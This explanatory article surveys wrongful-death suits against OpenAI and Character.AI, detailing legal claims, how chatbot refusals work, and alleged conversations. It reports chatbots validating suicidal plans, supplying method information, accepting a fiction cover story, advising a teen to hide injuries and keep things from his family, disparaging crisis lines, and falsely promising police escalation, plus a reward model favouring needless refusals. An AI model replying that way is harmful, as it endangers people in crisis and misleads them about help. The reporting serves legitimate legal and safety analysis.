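# Wrongful-death lawsuits over chatbot conversations about suicide methods

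## What are these lawsuits, and what must a family prove?

Since October 2024, families have sued chatbot makers over users' suicides. Most of the suits concern ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, or Character.AI, an app from Character Technologies for talking with role-played characters. The families allege that the chatbots discussed suicide methods with the person who died, expressed approval of the plan, or did not interrupt it. OpenAI denies responsibility. Character Technologies fought the first suit and later settled it. Anyone in distress can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, or contact a local crisis line elsewhere.

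Megan Garcia filed the first of these suits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in a Florida federal court on 22 October 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, had talked for months with a chatbot on Character.AI before he died that February, according to *Mom Sues AI Chatbot Character.AI in Federal Lawsuit After Sons Death*, a page from the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents her. The suit also named Google and Character.AI's two founders as defendants.

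Ten months later, on 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first such suit against OpenAI, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. Three more suits against Character.AI followed on 15 and 16 September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) announced that one of them concerns the death of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado. On 6 November, the same firm and the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) filed seven suits against OpenAI in California. Four concern deaths. The plaintiffs in the other three allege that they themselves suffered delusions and other psychological injury.

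Others have sued since. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker who killed his mother before dying by suicide, sued OpenAI in federal court in December 2025, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His mother's estate has a separate suit in state court. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died by suicide in October 2025, has brought a wrongful-death suit over Google's chatbot, Gemini. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. The family of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old, sued in October 2026.

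| Person who died | Age | Product | Court | Filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III (*Garcia*) | 14 | Character.AI | US District Court, Middle District of Florida | 22 October 2024 |
| Adam Raine | 16 | ChatGPT | San Francisco Superior Court | 26 August 2025 |
| Juliana Peralta (*Montoya*) | 13 | Character.AI | US District Court, Colorado | 15–16 September 2025 |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 (adult) | ChatGPT | Los Angeles Superior Court | 6 November 2025 |
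| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | ChatGPT | San Francisco Superior Court | 6 November 2025 |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 (adult) | ChatGPT | San Francisco Superior Court | 6 November 2025 |
| Joe Ceccanti (*Fox*) | 48 (adult) | ChatGPT | Los Angeles Superior Court | 6 November 2025 |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Adult | ChatGPT | US District Court, Northern District of California | December 2025 |
| Son of the plaintiff in *Gray* | 40 (adult) | ChatGPT | Los Angeles Superior Court | January 2026 |
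| Daughter of a Canadian plaintiff | 24 (adult) | ChatGPT | California state court | 11 June 2026 |
| Mathias Habib | 15 | ChatGPT | San Francisco Superior Court | 14 October 2026 |

Six of these eleven people were adults, and all six used ChatGPT. Public discussion has centered on teenagers, but parental controls and age checks do not protect a 23-year-old. The table is not a full count and omits the Gemini suit. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco had 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI before him by 1 December 2026, some over deaths and others over injuries. Nine state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge in the eight state suits of October 2026 as making unfounded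 claims of safety, which is a different thing to prove from responsibility for a death.

Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from complaints, which contain only what one side selected. The Raines' lawyers chose from thousands of chats. They acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes supplied crisis resources, which they call perfunctory; OpenAI counts more than 100 such referrals. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls the families' petition for joint handling of the California cases "a partisan presentation". The petition also gives Enneking's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another; the lawyers' press release gives it as 26.

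No jury has yet weighed any of this evidence. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that *Garcia* settled before the court reached the merits. At the start of December 2026, the parties in San Francisco were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product.

### What each claim requires

The Raines plead seven claims, and the four November death suits use nearly the same set. For each claim, the family must show that its account is more likely true than not, the ordinary standard in civil cases. The complaint gives the plaintiffs' reading of the law, and OpenAI disputes the premise of the product claims, that ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service".

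Strict liability for a design defect makes a manufacturer pay for harm from an unreasonably dangerous product even if the manufacturer was careful. The family must show that ChatGPT is a product, that its design was defective when it left OpenAI's control, that the person used it in a foreseeable way, and that the defect was a substantial factor in the death. Under California's "substantial factor" test of causation, the defect must have contributed more than trivially to the death but need not have been the only cause.

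In California, a family can show that a design is defective by proving either that the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. The Raines plead both. For the second test, they say OpenAI already had a safer design. They allege that ChatGPT automatically cut off requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about suicide.

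The consumer-expectation argument is easier to make for Adam Raine than for most of the adults. His parents allege that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to become a minor's trusted confidant and then supply instructions during a crisis. Joshua Enneking's mother has to say what an ordinary consumer expects when the user is 26, and people disagree about how far a product should second-guess an adult's questions.

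It is also difficult to say what "design" means here, because nobody writes a language model's individual replies the way a programmer writes the code that makes an ordinary program do a given thing. The National Law Review article suggests that this may make it harder to use the usual argument that the maker could have chosen a feasible alternative. The article predicts that evidence from the companies' files and from experts will show which safeguards were practical. The plaintiffs in *Raine* address this by focusing on decisions that people did make, such as the written rules for the model, its memory of earlier chats, and the absence of any automatic cut-off.

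A family can also sue for failure to warn. Under strict liability, they must show that the danger was known, or knowable from the science of the time, that ordinary users would not have recognized it, that the maker gave no adequate warning, and that the lack of one was a substantial factor in the death. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents base causation partly on the claim that a proper warning would have let them supervise or prevent their son's use. If the user was an adult living alone, the family would have to show that a warning would have changed what the user did, which is probably harder to prove about someone already in crisis.

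Negligence covers the same two failings, design and warning, but it depends on how the company behaved. The family must show that OpenAI owed its users reasonable care, that it did less than a careful company would have done, and that this failure was a substantial factor in the death. The Raines allege that OpenAI overruled its safety team and cut months of testing to launch GPT-4o, the model Adam used. A jury would almost have to believe some of these allegations to find OpenAI negligent on the Raines' theory, though it could find the product defective without believing any of them.

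The four November death suits add a variant called negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute counts as a failure of care. According to the families' petition, published with the Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026), all four rely on the California law against deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide. The Shamblin suit also relies on the manslaughter statute. Both are criminal laws, and the suicide statute requires a deliberate act, which is hard to apply to the output of software. The Raines cite the suicide statute in their unfair-competition claim, where they list violating it as one of the "unlawful" practices.

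That claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Raines base it on a small economic loss, Adam's monthly subscription fees, which they want returned. Their main aim in this claim is an injunction, a court order to change the product. Some of the changes they request, such as parental consent and reports to parents, concern only minors. Others have no age limit. The Raines ask the court to make ChatGPT automatically end conversations that turn to suicide methods, and refuse requests on that subject in a way no user can get around. Such an order would apply to ChatGPT's conversations with every adult who raises the subject, including a novelist or a nurse.

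The last two claims cover different people's losses. A wrongful-death claim belongs to the surviving relatives and covers their own losses, such as companionship, financial support and funeral costs. It requires a wrongful act that caused the death, so it can succeed only if at least one of the other theories does. A survival action continues the claims the dead person could have brought for pain and losses before death. The Raines seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, only through claims they bring on Adam's behalf. To get these damages, they must also prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard. They allege a conscious disregard for the safety of young users.

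The legal claims have different names outside California. *Garcia*, for example, combined strict liability and negligence with intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment and a claim under Florida's deceptive-practices statute.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Much of the argument over design is about why a chatbot declines some requests and answers others. A refusal here is a reply in which the chatbot declines to give what the user asked for, even if it continues the conversation. Three separate things produce refusals, and each can fail while the others work.

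Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, makes the model fluent and gives it a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous, but no reliable tendency to withhold any of it. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on scores that people or other models assign to its replies, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. If graders consistently prefer replies that withhold dangerous details and address the user's safety, the model will tend to respond that way to similar requests.

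It is only a tendency, though, and it can weaken in conversations that are long or unlike the training examples. The Raines cite test results from a document OpenAI published with its later model GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100 percent in the self-harm instructions category on tests with one question and one answer, but 73.5 percent on multi-turn tests, which run over a whole conversation.

Companies also write down what counts as a good reply. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Such rules guide the graders and the training examples, and developers can also put instructions in the text a model processes before the user's first message. A rule to take care with a subject leaves much more to the model's learned judgment than a flat prohibition does. The Raines complain that OpenAI used a flat prohibition for copyright but a looser rule for suicide.

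Finally, a separate program called a moderation classifier scores messages for categories such as self-harm. A score has no effect until the company chooses a threshold and decides whether messages above it should block the reply, show a crisis line, end the chat, or send the exchange to a human reviewer. According to the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but no safeguard ended the conversations or notified his parents. If that is right, the system detected the risk, but OpenAI had not set it up to respond adequately. That helps the plaintiffs more than a failure to detect the risk would, because it points to a choice that people at OpenAI made.

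### Four kinds of alleged conduct

The complaints combine several different things that a chatbot might do wrong. The differences matter because a rule that prevents one may not prevent the others.

One kind of alleged conduct is giving method information, meaning any statement about how a person could end their life, from general facts to specific instructions. Most disputes about refusal policy concern this kind. Another is validation, a reply that treats a suicidal wish or plan as reasonable, admirable or settled. A chatbot can validate while refusing every question about methods, and it can state a general fact about methods while urging the person to get help. A third is helping with a plan or a note, such as by drafting a farewell message or assisting with practical arrangements. The last is continuing the conversation instead of stopping it or alerting someone.

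The Raines allege all four. The Habib family's case, as The San Francisco Focal reports it, involves the other three but not method information. Mathias's father alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death, helped with arrangements for after his son's death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If those allegations are accurate, even a perfect ban on method information would not have changed the exchanges the newspaper describes.

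Proving causation also differs for each kind of allegation. If the allegation is that the chatbot supplied method information, the family can compare that information with how the person died, and the company can reply that the person got it elsewhere. If the allegation is validation, a jury must judge whether the chatbot's words influenced someone who may have been suicidal long before. If the allegation is a failure to alert, the family must show that someone would have received the alert and acted in time. For a 16-year-old, that would usually be a parent. For an adult, it might be the police, a crisis team, or a relative the user never agreed to involve, and a court would first have to decide that the company owed the user a duty to send the alert.

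## What do the filings say the chatbots said about methods?

The alleged conversations differ considerably from case to case, and information about methods is central to only some of them. The Raines give the fullest account in their complaint, which quotes Adam's exchanges with ChatGPT at length and in date order, so readers can follow how the replies allegedly changed.

### How the conversations in *Raine* developed

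Adam used ChatGPT mostly for schoolwork in September 2024, but by late fall he was telling it that he felt lonely and numb. In December, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, he wrote that knowing suicide was possible calmed him when his anxiety was bad. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone, that there was no shame in such thoughts, and that many anxious people find comfort in imagining a way out. A counselor might well say the first two things, but the Raines object to the third and say that a trusted person would have urged him to get professional help.

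Adam began asking ChatGPT about methods in January 2025. The Raines say that he repeatedly asked about a method, received detailed information, sometimes with crisis resources, and then asked for more and got it. Some of the replies they quote are better than that description suggests. On 10 March, Adam asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal. It answered that he was describing suicidal ideation, and when he said he had made preparations, it told him that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". When he wrote in a series of messages that he would die that night, ChatGPT gently suggested after each one that he reach out for help, but it continued the conversation.

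By 21 March Adam was asking about only one method. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave him technical information about it, including some he had not asked for. Early the next morning he told ChatGPT that he had attempted suicide, and his parents say his messages show that he had followed its instructions precisely. This is probably the complaint's most important passage on causation, because the attempt came within about a day of the information and Adam himself described the connection. ChatGPT replied that he was not an idiot and treated the attempt as proof that he was not weak.

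Adam, who was 16, also began to upload photographs. On 24 March he sent one of an injury from another attempt and asked whether anyone would notice it. ChatGPT's reply included advice on hiding it. He then wrote that he had tried to let his mother see the injury and she had said nothing, and ChatGPT told him that he was not invisible to it. Three days later he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to, and suggested making their conversation the first place where someone saw him. This reply may be the hardest to defend of everything the Raines allege, and it contains no information about methods.

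In another exchange on 27 March, Adam reported a third attempt and said he felt no effects. ChatGPT warned him that he was in serious danger even if he felt fine, and suggested medical attention. The Raines complain that it did nothing more. A rule against all statements about a method's effects would have prevented this warning. On 4 April, when Adam uploaded photographs of fresh self-inflicted wounds, ChatGPT gave first-aid advice, then moved on to his depression after he told it the injuries were minor.

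Two days later, the Raines allege, ChatGPT discussed suicide in aesthetic terms and praised a plan Adam described. The next day he called his death inevitable and talked about timing it around the start of the school year. ChatGPT answered that this made complete sense.

Newspapers have repeated the allegation that ChatGPT offered to help with a note more than any other, but the complaint describes the offer inconsistently. The opening summary says that ChatGPT offered to write a first draft five days before Adam's death. The detailed account dates the offer to the early morning of 10 April, the day before he died, and quotes ChatGPT offering to help him write a letter to his parents, or to keep him company while he wrote it. The quoted words also refer to a letter "before August", because Adam had named a date in August for his death. These details don't make the offer harmless, but they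 affect whether anyone reading the exchange would have thought the danger immediate, which matters if the claim is that nobody raised an alarm.

In the last exchange, on 11 April, Adam uploaded a photograph of his preparations and asked whether they would work. ChatGPT allegedly assessed them technically, offered to help improve them, and said they could talk about whatever was behind his curiosity. Adam then told it plainly what he intended. ChatGPT thanked him for being honest, confirmed its assessment, and attributed his wish to die to exhaustion, not weakness. His mother found his body a few hours later.

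Over the whole period, the Raines count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, about six times as many. This comparison is of limited use because ChatGPT writes much longer messages than its users do, and because a mention counts the same whether the reply names a suicide hotline or praises a plan. OpenAI counts more than 100 crisis referrals, which must account for some of the 1,275 mentions. Neither side has published a count that sorts the mentions by what the reply was doing, which would be more useful.

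### How the suits compare

The table sorts ten of the suits by whether the family makes method information a main allegation.

| Suit | Age | Method information | What else the family stresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine* | 16 | Yes, over several months | Validation, secrecy from his parents, an offer to help with a note |
| *Lacey* | 17 | Yes | Dependence on ChatGPT |
| *Enneking* | 26 | Yes | Validation, a false assurance that police would be alerted |
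| *Shamblin* | 23 | Yes, late in the conversations | Isolation from family, hours of encouragement |
| *Carrier* | 24 | Yes, from April 2025 | Validation, criticism of crisis lines |
| *Fox* (Joe Ceccanti) | 48 | Not the main allegation | Delusional beliefs |
| *Gray* | 40 | Not the main allegation | A romantic picture of death |
| *Garcia* | 14 | Not the main allegation | Attachment to a role-played character |
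| *Montoya* (Juliana Peralta) | 13 | Not the main allegation | No help when she disclosed suicidal thoughts |
| *Habib* | 15 | Not the main allegation | Months of talk about life and death, no alert |

Joshua Enneking's case is the closest adult equivalent to Adam's. His mother's lawyers summarize it in Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. They allege that over some months ChatGPT affirmed his feeling that suicide was the only way out and gave him detailed information about obtaining and using a means. They also make an unusual allegation, that ChatGPT had told him it would escalate the chat so police could intervene if he described an imminent plan in detail. On the day he died in August 2025, he spent hours supplying that detail. The lawyers say that nobody came and that there was no system of human review.

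If that is accurate, the false assurance may matter more to the case than the method information. A company can argue that it has no general duty to report an adult's private conversations, but that argument is harder to make when its product told the adult to expect a report and the adult apparently acted on that assurance. The alleged error also has little to do with suicide policy. Language models often give wrong answers about their own features, in this case about whether help would come.

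The account of Zane Shamblin's case gives more space to encouragement than to information. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes a final exchange lasting hours, in which ChatGPT repeatedly asked the 23-year-old whether it was time yet and later described what awaited him after death in comforting terms. The lawyers allege encouragement first and detailed instructions afterwards. The suit includes a transcript of the exchange, so a court will have more evidence from that night than a few quoted replies.

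*Shamblin v. OpenAI* (2026), the family's amended complaint, devotes much of its length to the two years before Zane's death. In November 2023, when Zane asked ChatGPT how it was going, it answered that it was "just a computer program" without feelings. By the end of 2024, it was greeting him in slang and using a nickname. In mid-2025, after he described panicking when his mother called about a job, it allegedly explained the panic as a reaction to years of judgment at home. His parents say nothing in his chats had suggested any such history. They allege that through such exchanges ChatGPT had persuaded him by the final night that it was his only friend. A filter for information about suicide methods would not have blocked these exchanges.

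According to the same complaint, Zane wrote in July 2025 that he was on AI apps from 11 in the morning until 3 at night, and his parents refer to "AI products like, and including, ChatGPT". OpenAI is likely to use this, because a jury deciding what influenced him would care how much of that time he spent with ChatGPT and what responses he got from the other products.

Amaurie Lacey's father alleges that ChatGPT gave his 17-year-old son technical information about a method. *Raine* and *Enneking* make similar allegations, as does the suit by Alice Carrier's mother. According to *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), Alice, a web developer in Montreal, asked ChatGPT to compare methods on 17 April 2025. *Canadian mother sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT encouraged her daughter’s suicide* (Patriquin, 2026) reports the suit's claim that the chatbot answered. That summer she also asked several times about the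 effects of misusing a prescription medicine and received long factual replies.

Even so, almost all the ChatGPT replies her mother describes from the last two days validate Alice. Alice wrote that she saw no other way out, and ChatGPT replied that in her position it would probably feel the same. Their last conversation, on the afternoon of 2 July 2025, was about Alice's girlfriend. ChatGPT took Alice's side, suggested that the girlfriend might be seeing someone else, and ended by telling Alice that it was with her. A friend had set out to visit, but Alice told the friend not to come. Alice died that night. Her mother also alleges that ChatGPT automatically titled one of the previous day's chats "Trying Again Together".

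### Suits about attachment, delusion or silence

The other suits have less to do with methods. Joe Ceccanti's widow alleges that her husband, 48, had used ChatGPT for a long time without trouble before he came to believe that it was conscious and broke down. In their petition for joint handling, published with the order of the Superior Court of California, the families attribute his death to "AI-related delusional disorder" and suicidal ideation. This attribution is less informative than it looks because the petition uses the same sentence for all five deaths it covers, including Adam Raine's, even though the exchanges the Raines quote show despair rather than delusion.

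In *Gray*, the mother of a 40-year-old man alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death for him and turned a picture book he had loved as a child into a lullaby about his own suicide. A request like that is hard to catch with any rule about methods, because the text need not mention a method and people write elegies and dark lullabies for many reasons.

The Character.AI suits have even less to do with methods. The app is for conversation with characters, and users expect the characters to stay in role. Megan Garcia alleges that her son, Sewell, formed a romantic and sexual attachment to a chatbot playing a character from a fantasy TV series. By her account, the character asked him whether he had a plan for suicide, and when he expressed doubt about it, replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. In the final exchange, she alleges, he wrote about coming home to the character, and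 it urged him to.

Out of context, a request to come home is affectionate and ordinary. A moderation classifier that scored the message by itself would be unlikely to flag it, and a ban on method information would not apply. To recognize the danger, a system would have to track what "home" had come to mean over months of role-play.

In the Colorado suit, Juliana Peralta's parents allege that their 13-year-old told one of the app's characters she was going to write a suicide letter, and that the app neither directed her to help nor told an adult. They also allege that its characters drew her away from her family and friends. The case for involving a parent is very strong when a child is that young, and the families of Character.AI users do not need to prove that a chatbot taught users anything.

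### What happened when users gave a reason

People may ask about suicide methods because they are writing a novel, treating patients, worried about a friend, or curious after reading the news, and a chatbot usually can't verify the reason they give. In the filings, the clearest example of a stated reason changing a reply is in *Raine*. ChatGPT told Adam that it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing, and that it was there for him if his reasons were personal. When he then asked a more specific question, ChatGPT at first resisted and gave crisis resources. He replied that he was building a character, and it thanked him for clarifying and gave him the information as realistic detail for fiction.

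The Raines argue that ChatGPT in effect taught their son Adam how to get past its safeguards. The order of events supports them, since ChatGPT mentioned writing before he did. They also argue that ChatGPT should not have accepted writing as an explanation from Adam, because OpenAI's system already had a record of him describing his wish to die for months and recently saying he would do it that night. A novelist who sent the same messages without that history would have received much the same reply, and most people would not object to it.

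The strength of that argument depends on whether Adam's earlier disclosures were in the text the model processed when it replied, which nobody outside OpenAI can yet establish. The Raines say ChatGPT answered with "the full history" of his suicidal ideation. But OpenAI describes the memory feature, in passages quoted in *Carrier v. OpenAI*, as saving details that might be useful later, which need not include every past message. If the disclosures were in the text the model processed, it replied as though a cover story were true when the same text contradicted it. If they were not, the failure was in the design of the memory feature, which carried his hobbies and age from one chat to the next but not his suicide attempts. Either failure could support a claim of defect, but each would need a different repair.

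In Adam's last exchange, in April, ChatGPT referred to his curiosity and described its help as a way of making things safer, though he had mentioned neither. He then corrected it and gave his real purpose, but according to his parents the technical discussion continued. ChatGPT had already provided information in March on the basis of a false reason, so asking users why they wanted to know and believing their answers would not have been enough here.

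Alice may not have needed to give a reason for her questions about medicine, because the subject is ordinary. Her mother mentions no cover story. ChatGPT gave a long factual answer and offered to continue on topics including how to support someone recovering from misuse. That offer would be sensible for a worried relative, and pharmacists and health websites publish similar information. Kristie Carrier argues that the questions were a sign of danger coming from someone who had already said she wanted to die. As with Adam, the complaint is more about who was asking than what the answer contained.

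### Referrals and refusals in the families' own accounts

The families' own filings describe times when ChatGPT pointed these people toward help. In January 2024, when Zane Shamblin mentioned overthinking and said he was putting off finding a therapist, ChatGPT encouraged him to see one and suggested how to describe what he wanted. When Alice Carrier asked in March 2024 how to deal with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT advised her to contact someone she trusted, call a helpline, consider therapy, make a safety plan, and avoid alcohol and drugs. When she wrote that she wanted to die, it directed her to emergency services or a crisis line. Her mother's lawyers call this advice appropriate.

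ChatGPT still made referrals in 2025, but it became easier to talk out of them. Around the start of July, it suggested a crisis line to Alice. She replied that such lines only hang up on people or send the police. According to the complaint, ChatGPT agreed at once, said that for people like her a crisis line could feel "downright dangerous", and told her it would not press her about it that night.

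Some adults have had bad experiences with crisis lines or police, and repeating the same phone number to someone who has just explained why it is useless to her may end the conversation. A counselor might acknowledge the experience and then look for a different person or service she would accept. Kristie Carrier alleges that ChatGPT acknowledged Alice's experience, added its own criticisms, and offered itself as the alternative. A month earlier, when Alice wrote that she was considering ways to die, it had offered to be the "person" who sat with her.

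The same complaint quotes a refusal: "But I can't help you die. I won't help you die." The lawyers call this a lie because, they argue, the surrounding replies were helping Alice die by validating her despair and disparaging the alternatives. Their point about the surrounding replies is sound, though "lie" is an odd word for a language model's output. Someone who counted refusals in Alice's chats would score this reply as a success. Someone who counted crisis referrals would do the same for the evening of 1 July, when ChatGPT gave her the crisis number, told her to reach out to someone, and then invited her to keep talking.

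According to the filings, ChatGPT often gave a protective reply but then abandoned it. In *Raine*, it did so when Adam said he was writing fiction, and again when he insisted that his wounds were minor. In *Carrier*, it did so when Alice said the hotlines were no good. One message from the user was enough each time. ChatGPT might have passed a safety test in all three exchanges if the test had graded only one answer to one question.

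OpenAI can cite the referrals as evidence of care, while the families can use them, much as the Raines use the flagged messages, to argue that the system had detected the danger.

### Whether the 2026 suits describe a different product

Most of the suits are about GPT-4o. According to the petition, all eight of its cases involve that model and harm that arose in or after April 2025. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's review of product-liability suits, likewise describes *Shamblin* as a claim about ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o. The timing could mean that something went wrong with the model that spring, but ChatGPT's weekly users also grew from around 500 million in March 2025 to over 700 million in August, by the petition's figures. More users would mean more deaths among them whatever the model did.

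*Carrier* was filed in June 2026 but belongs to the same group, because Alice died in July 2025 after using GPT-4o. It gives a more detailed account of when the replies changed. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became Alice's default model. In January 2025, when Alice wrote that she wanted to hurt herself, ChatGPT encouraged her to seek human company, a reply her mother's lawyers call appropriate. They blame the later change on a series of updates between November 2024 and summer 2025 that made the model warmer and more personal. These include one in late April 2025 that OpenAI withdrew about a week later because its answers were too agreeable.

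This chronology complicates another part of the same complaint, in which Kristie Carrier repeats the Raines' allegation that OpenAI rushed its safety testing before the May 2024 launch. If the model was still answering Alice properly eight months after that launch, the testing that mattered most in her case was whatever OpenAI did or did not do before the later updates. The dates also suggest that agreeableness does not fully explain ChatGPT's answers about methods. Alice asked it to compare methods on 17 April, a few days before the update that the lawyers blame for the worst of its flattery. Correcting that update could have reduced the validation without changing the information ChatGPT gave about methods.

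OpenAI responded publicly to the suit by saying that the conversations took place on an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It also said that its models are trained to direct people to real-world support when they express an intention to harm themselves (Hamit, 2026, *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide*). The model's retirement is relevant to the court order Kristie Carrier wants, which would make ChatGPT automatically stop conversations about self-harm. It has little bearing on damages, which depend on the product Alice was using.

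Mathias Habib's conversations with ChatGPT began in January 2026, about five months after OpenAI released GPT-5, so they come closer to showing how a later product behaved. He died on 22 April. Tech Justice Law's (2026) announcement of the suit does not name the model he used, so it would be premature to treat the case as evidence about any particular one. Tech Justice Law alleges that ChatGPT led a healthy 15-year-old, "unprompted", into conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom.

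Mathias brought up Stoicism himself, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). He had decided to read the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, and he first asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His family alleges that over the next three months the conversations moved from Stoicism to Nietzsche and then to nihilism. In a longer statement, printed in Arabic in LBCI's *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته* (2026), the family adds that ChatGPT described suicide approvingly in the chat logs while it had his age on record.

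On 30 March, shortly after two in the morning, he asked ChatGPT directly whether he should end his life. His parents allege that it alerted nobody in the 23 days before he died. If ChatGPT firmly told him not to and told him where to get help, their claim about that night rests wholly on a duty to tell them. If its answer was equivocal, they also have a validation claim. They further allege that on the night of his death ChatGPT helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear afterwards. Scheduling a post is an everyday task, so a system would have reason to flag the request only if it connected it with what he had asked three weeks earlier.

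The Lebanese police investigation is unusual in these cases because it was separate from the lawsuit, but so far its findings are public only through the family and their lawyers. They say investigators found no history of mental illness or family conflict and named prolonged, personalized philosophical discussion with an AI as a contributing factor. The Habibs allege that the conversations caused the suicidal thoughts, while the Raines and the Carriers describe people who told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts they already had. The Habibs' accusation is more serious and harder to prove.

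One case cannot show that newer versions of ChatGPT have stopped giving out method information. They may have stopped, and the failures now reaching court may be the ones that a refusal does not prevent. It is equally possible that Mathias did not ask. A family has now sued over conversations held well after the first suits made OpenAI aware of the problem, and their main allegations concern philosophy, a boy's age and the lack of an alert.

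## What were the models told to do when a user raised suicide?

The Raines argue that the replies Adam received followed from OpenAI's written rules. They added this claim in October 2025 in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards against suicide in May 2024 and again in February 2025 to keep users talking. *News Alert* (2025), a summary issued for the filing, says the amendment changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. That change could greatly affect punitive damages.

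Most of the rules are public, and they support about half of the claim. OpenAI told its models to stay in conversations about suicide, and it made that instruction firmer over time. But every published version of the rules also prohibited the models from helping with suicide.

| Rules | On methods | On a user in distress | On staying in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of July 2022 | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | Nothing in the published part | Nothing in the published part |
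| Model Spec, 8 May 2024 | Must not encourage or enable self-harm | Let the user feel heard, encourage support, give crisis resources | Should not change or quit the conversation |
| Model Spec, 12 February 2025 | Same ban, under its own heading | Longer instructions on empathy, with the same referrals | Should never change or quit the conversation |
| Model Spec, 11 April 2025 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

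### The 2022 guideline

OpenAI dated its first guidelines July 2022, updated them that December after ChatGPT's launch, and published them in February 2023, as Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’*. The guidelines list several kinds of inappropriate content, including hate, malware and self-harm. If a user requests any of these, the assistant should refuse with a reply such as "I can't answer that".

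The guideline is about requests for content, though the Raines read it as a ban on any discussion of suicide. It doesn't cover someone who writes that they want to die, because that person hasn't asked for any content. It also doesn't include an instruction for ChatGPT to end the conversation, although the amended complaint later describes the old rule as if it did.

OpenAI wrote guidelines for the human reviewers who rated sample replies during training. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), the company said it was sharing only the portion on political and controversial topics. OpenAI may also have written fuller instructions about users in distress that nobody outside the company has read.

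According to another family's filing, ChatGPT gave Alice Carrier advice on coping with suicidal thoughts in March 2024, two months before the first alleged removal. This suggests that ChatGPT was not refusing to discuss suicide in this period, either because OpenAI had no rule against all such discussion or because the model wasn't following one.

The 2022 guideline was stricter than the later self-harm rules in one respect, because it covered content that "depicts" suicide, a word the later rules don't use. Read literally, that includes a suicide scene in a novel, and it would have included Adam's request for realistic detail about a character. This is probably the Raines' best example of a lost safeguard against method information, though restoring it would also stop ChatGPT from helping novelists write such scenes.

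### From a written rule to a reply

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), researchers at OpenAI, describe one way of turning a written policy into trained behavior in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They split a policy into short statements about a reply, such as "contains an apology" or "is judgmental", and had a second model estimate the probability that each was true. During training, each reply earned a total score:

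total score = helpfulness score + (weight 1 × probability 1) + (weight 2 × probability 2) + …

The weights are positive or negative depending on the policy. For self-harm, the researchers aimed for what they call a soft refusal, in which the model acknowledges the user's emotional state and declines to give methods. Their policy allowed stories in which a character dies by suicide. The researchers say the policy was an example that did not reflect any real content policy, so it can't establish what ChatGPT was trained to do.

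Their paper describes two experiments that went wrong in ways no policy called for. In one, safety examples made up 1 percent of the data used to train the scoring model. Too few of those examples marked refusing a harmless request as a mistake, and the scoring model came to rate needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. In the other, some of the people ranking replies about self-harm preferred those with a US hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. The Model Spec is good evidence of how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, but much weaker evidence of how they behaved.

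### May 2024: stay in the conversation

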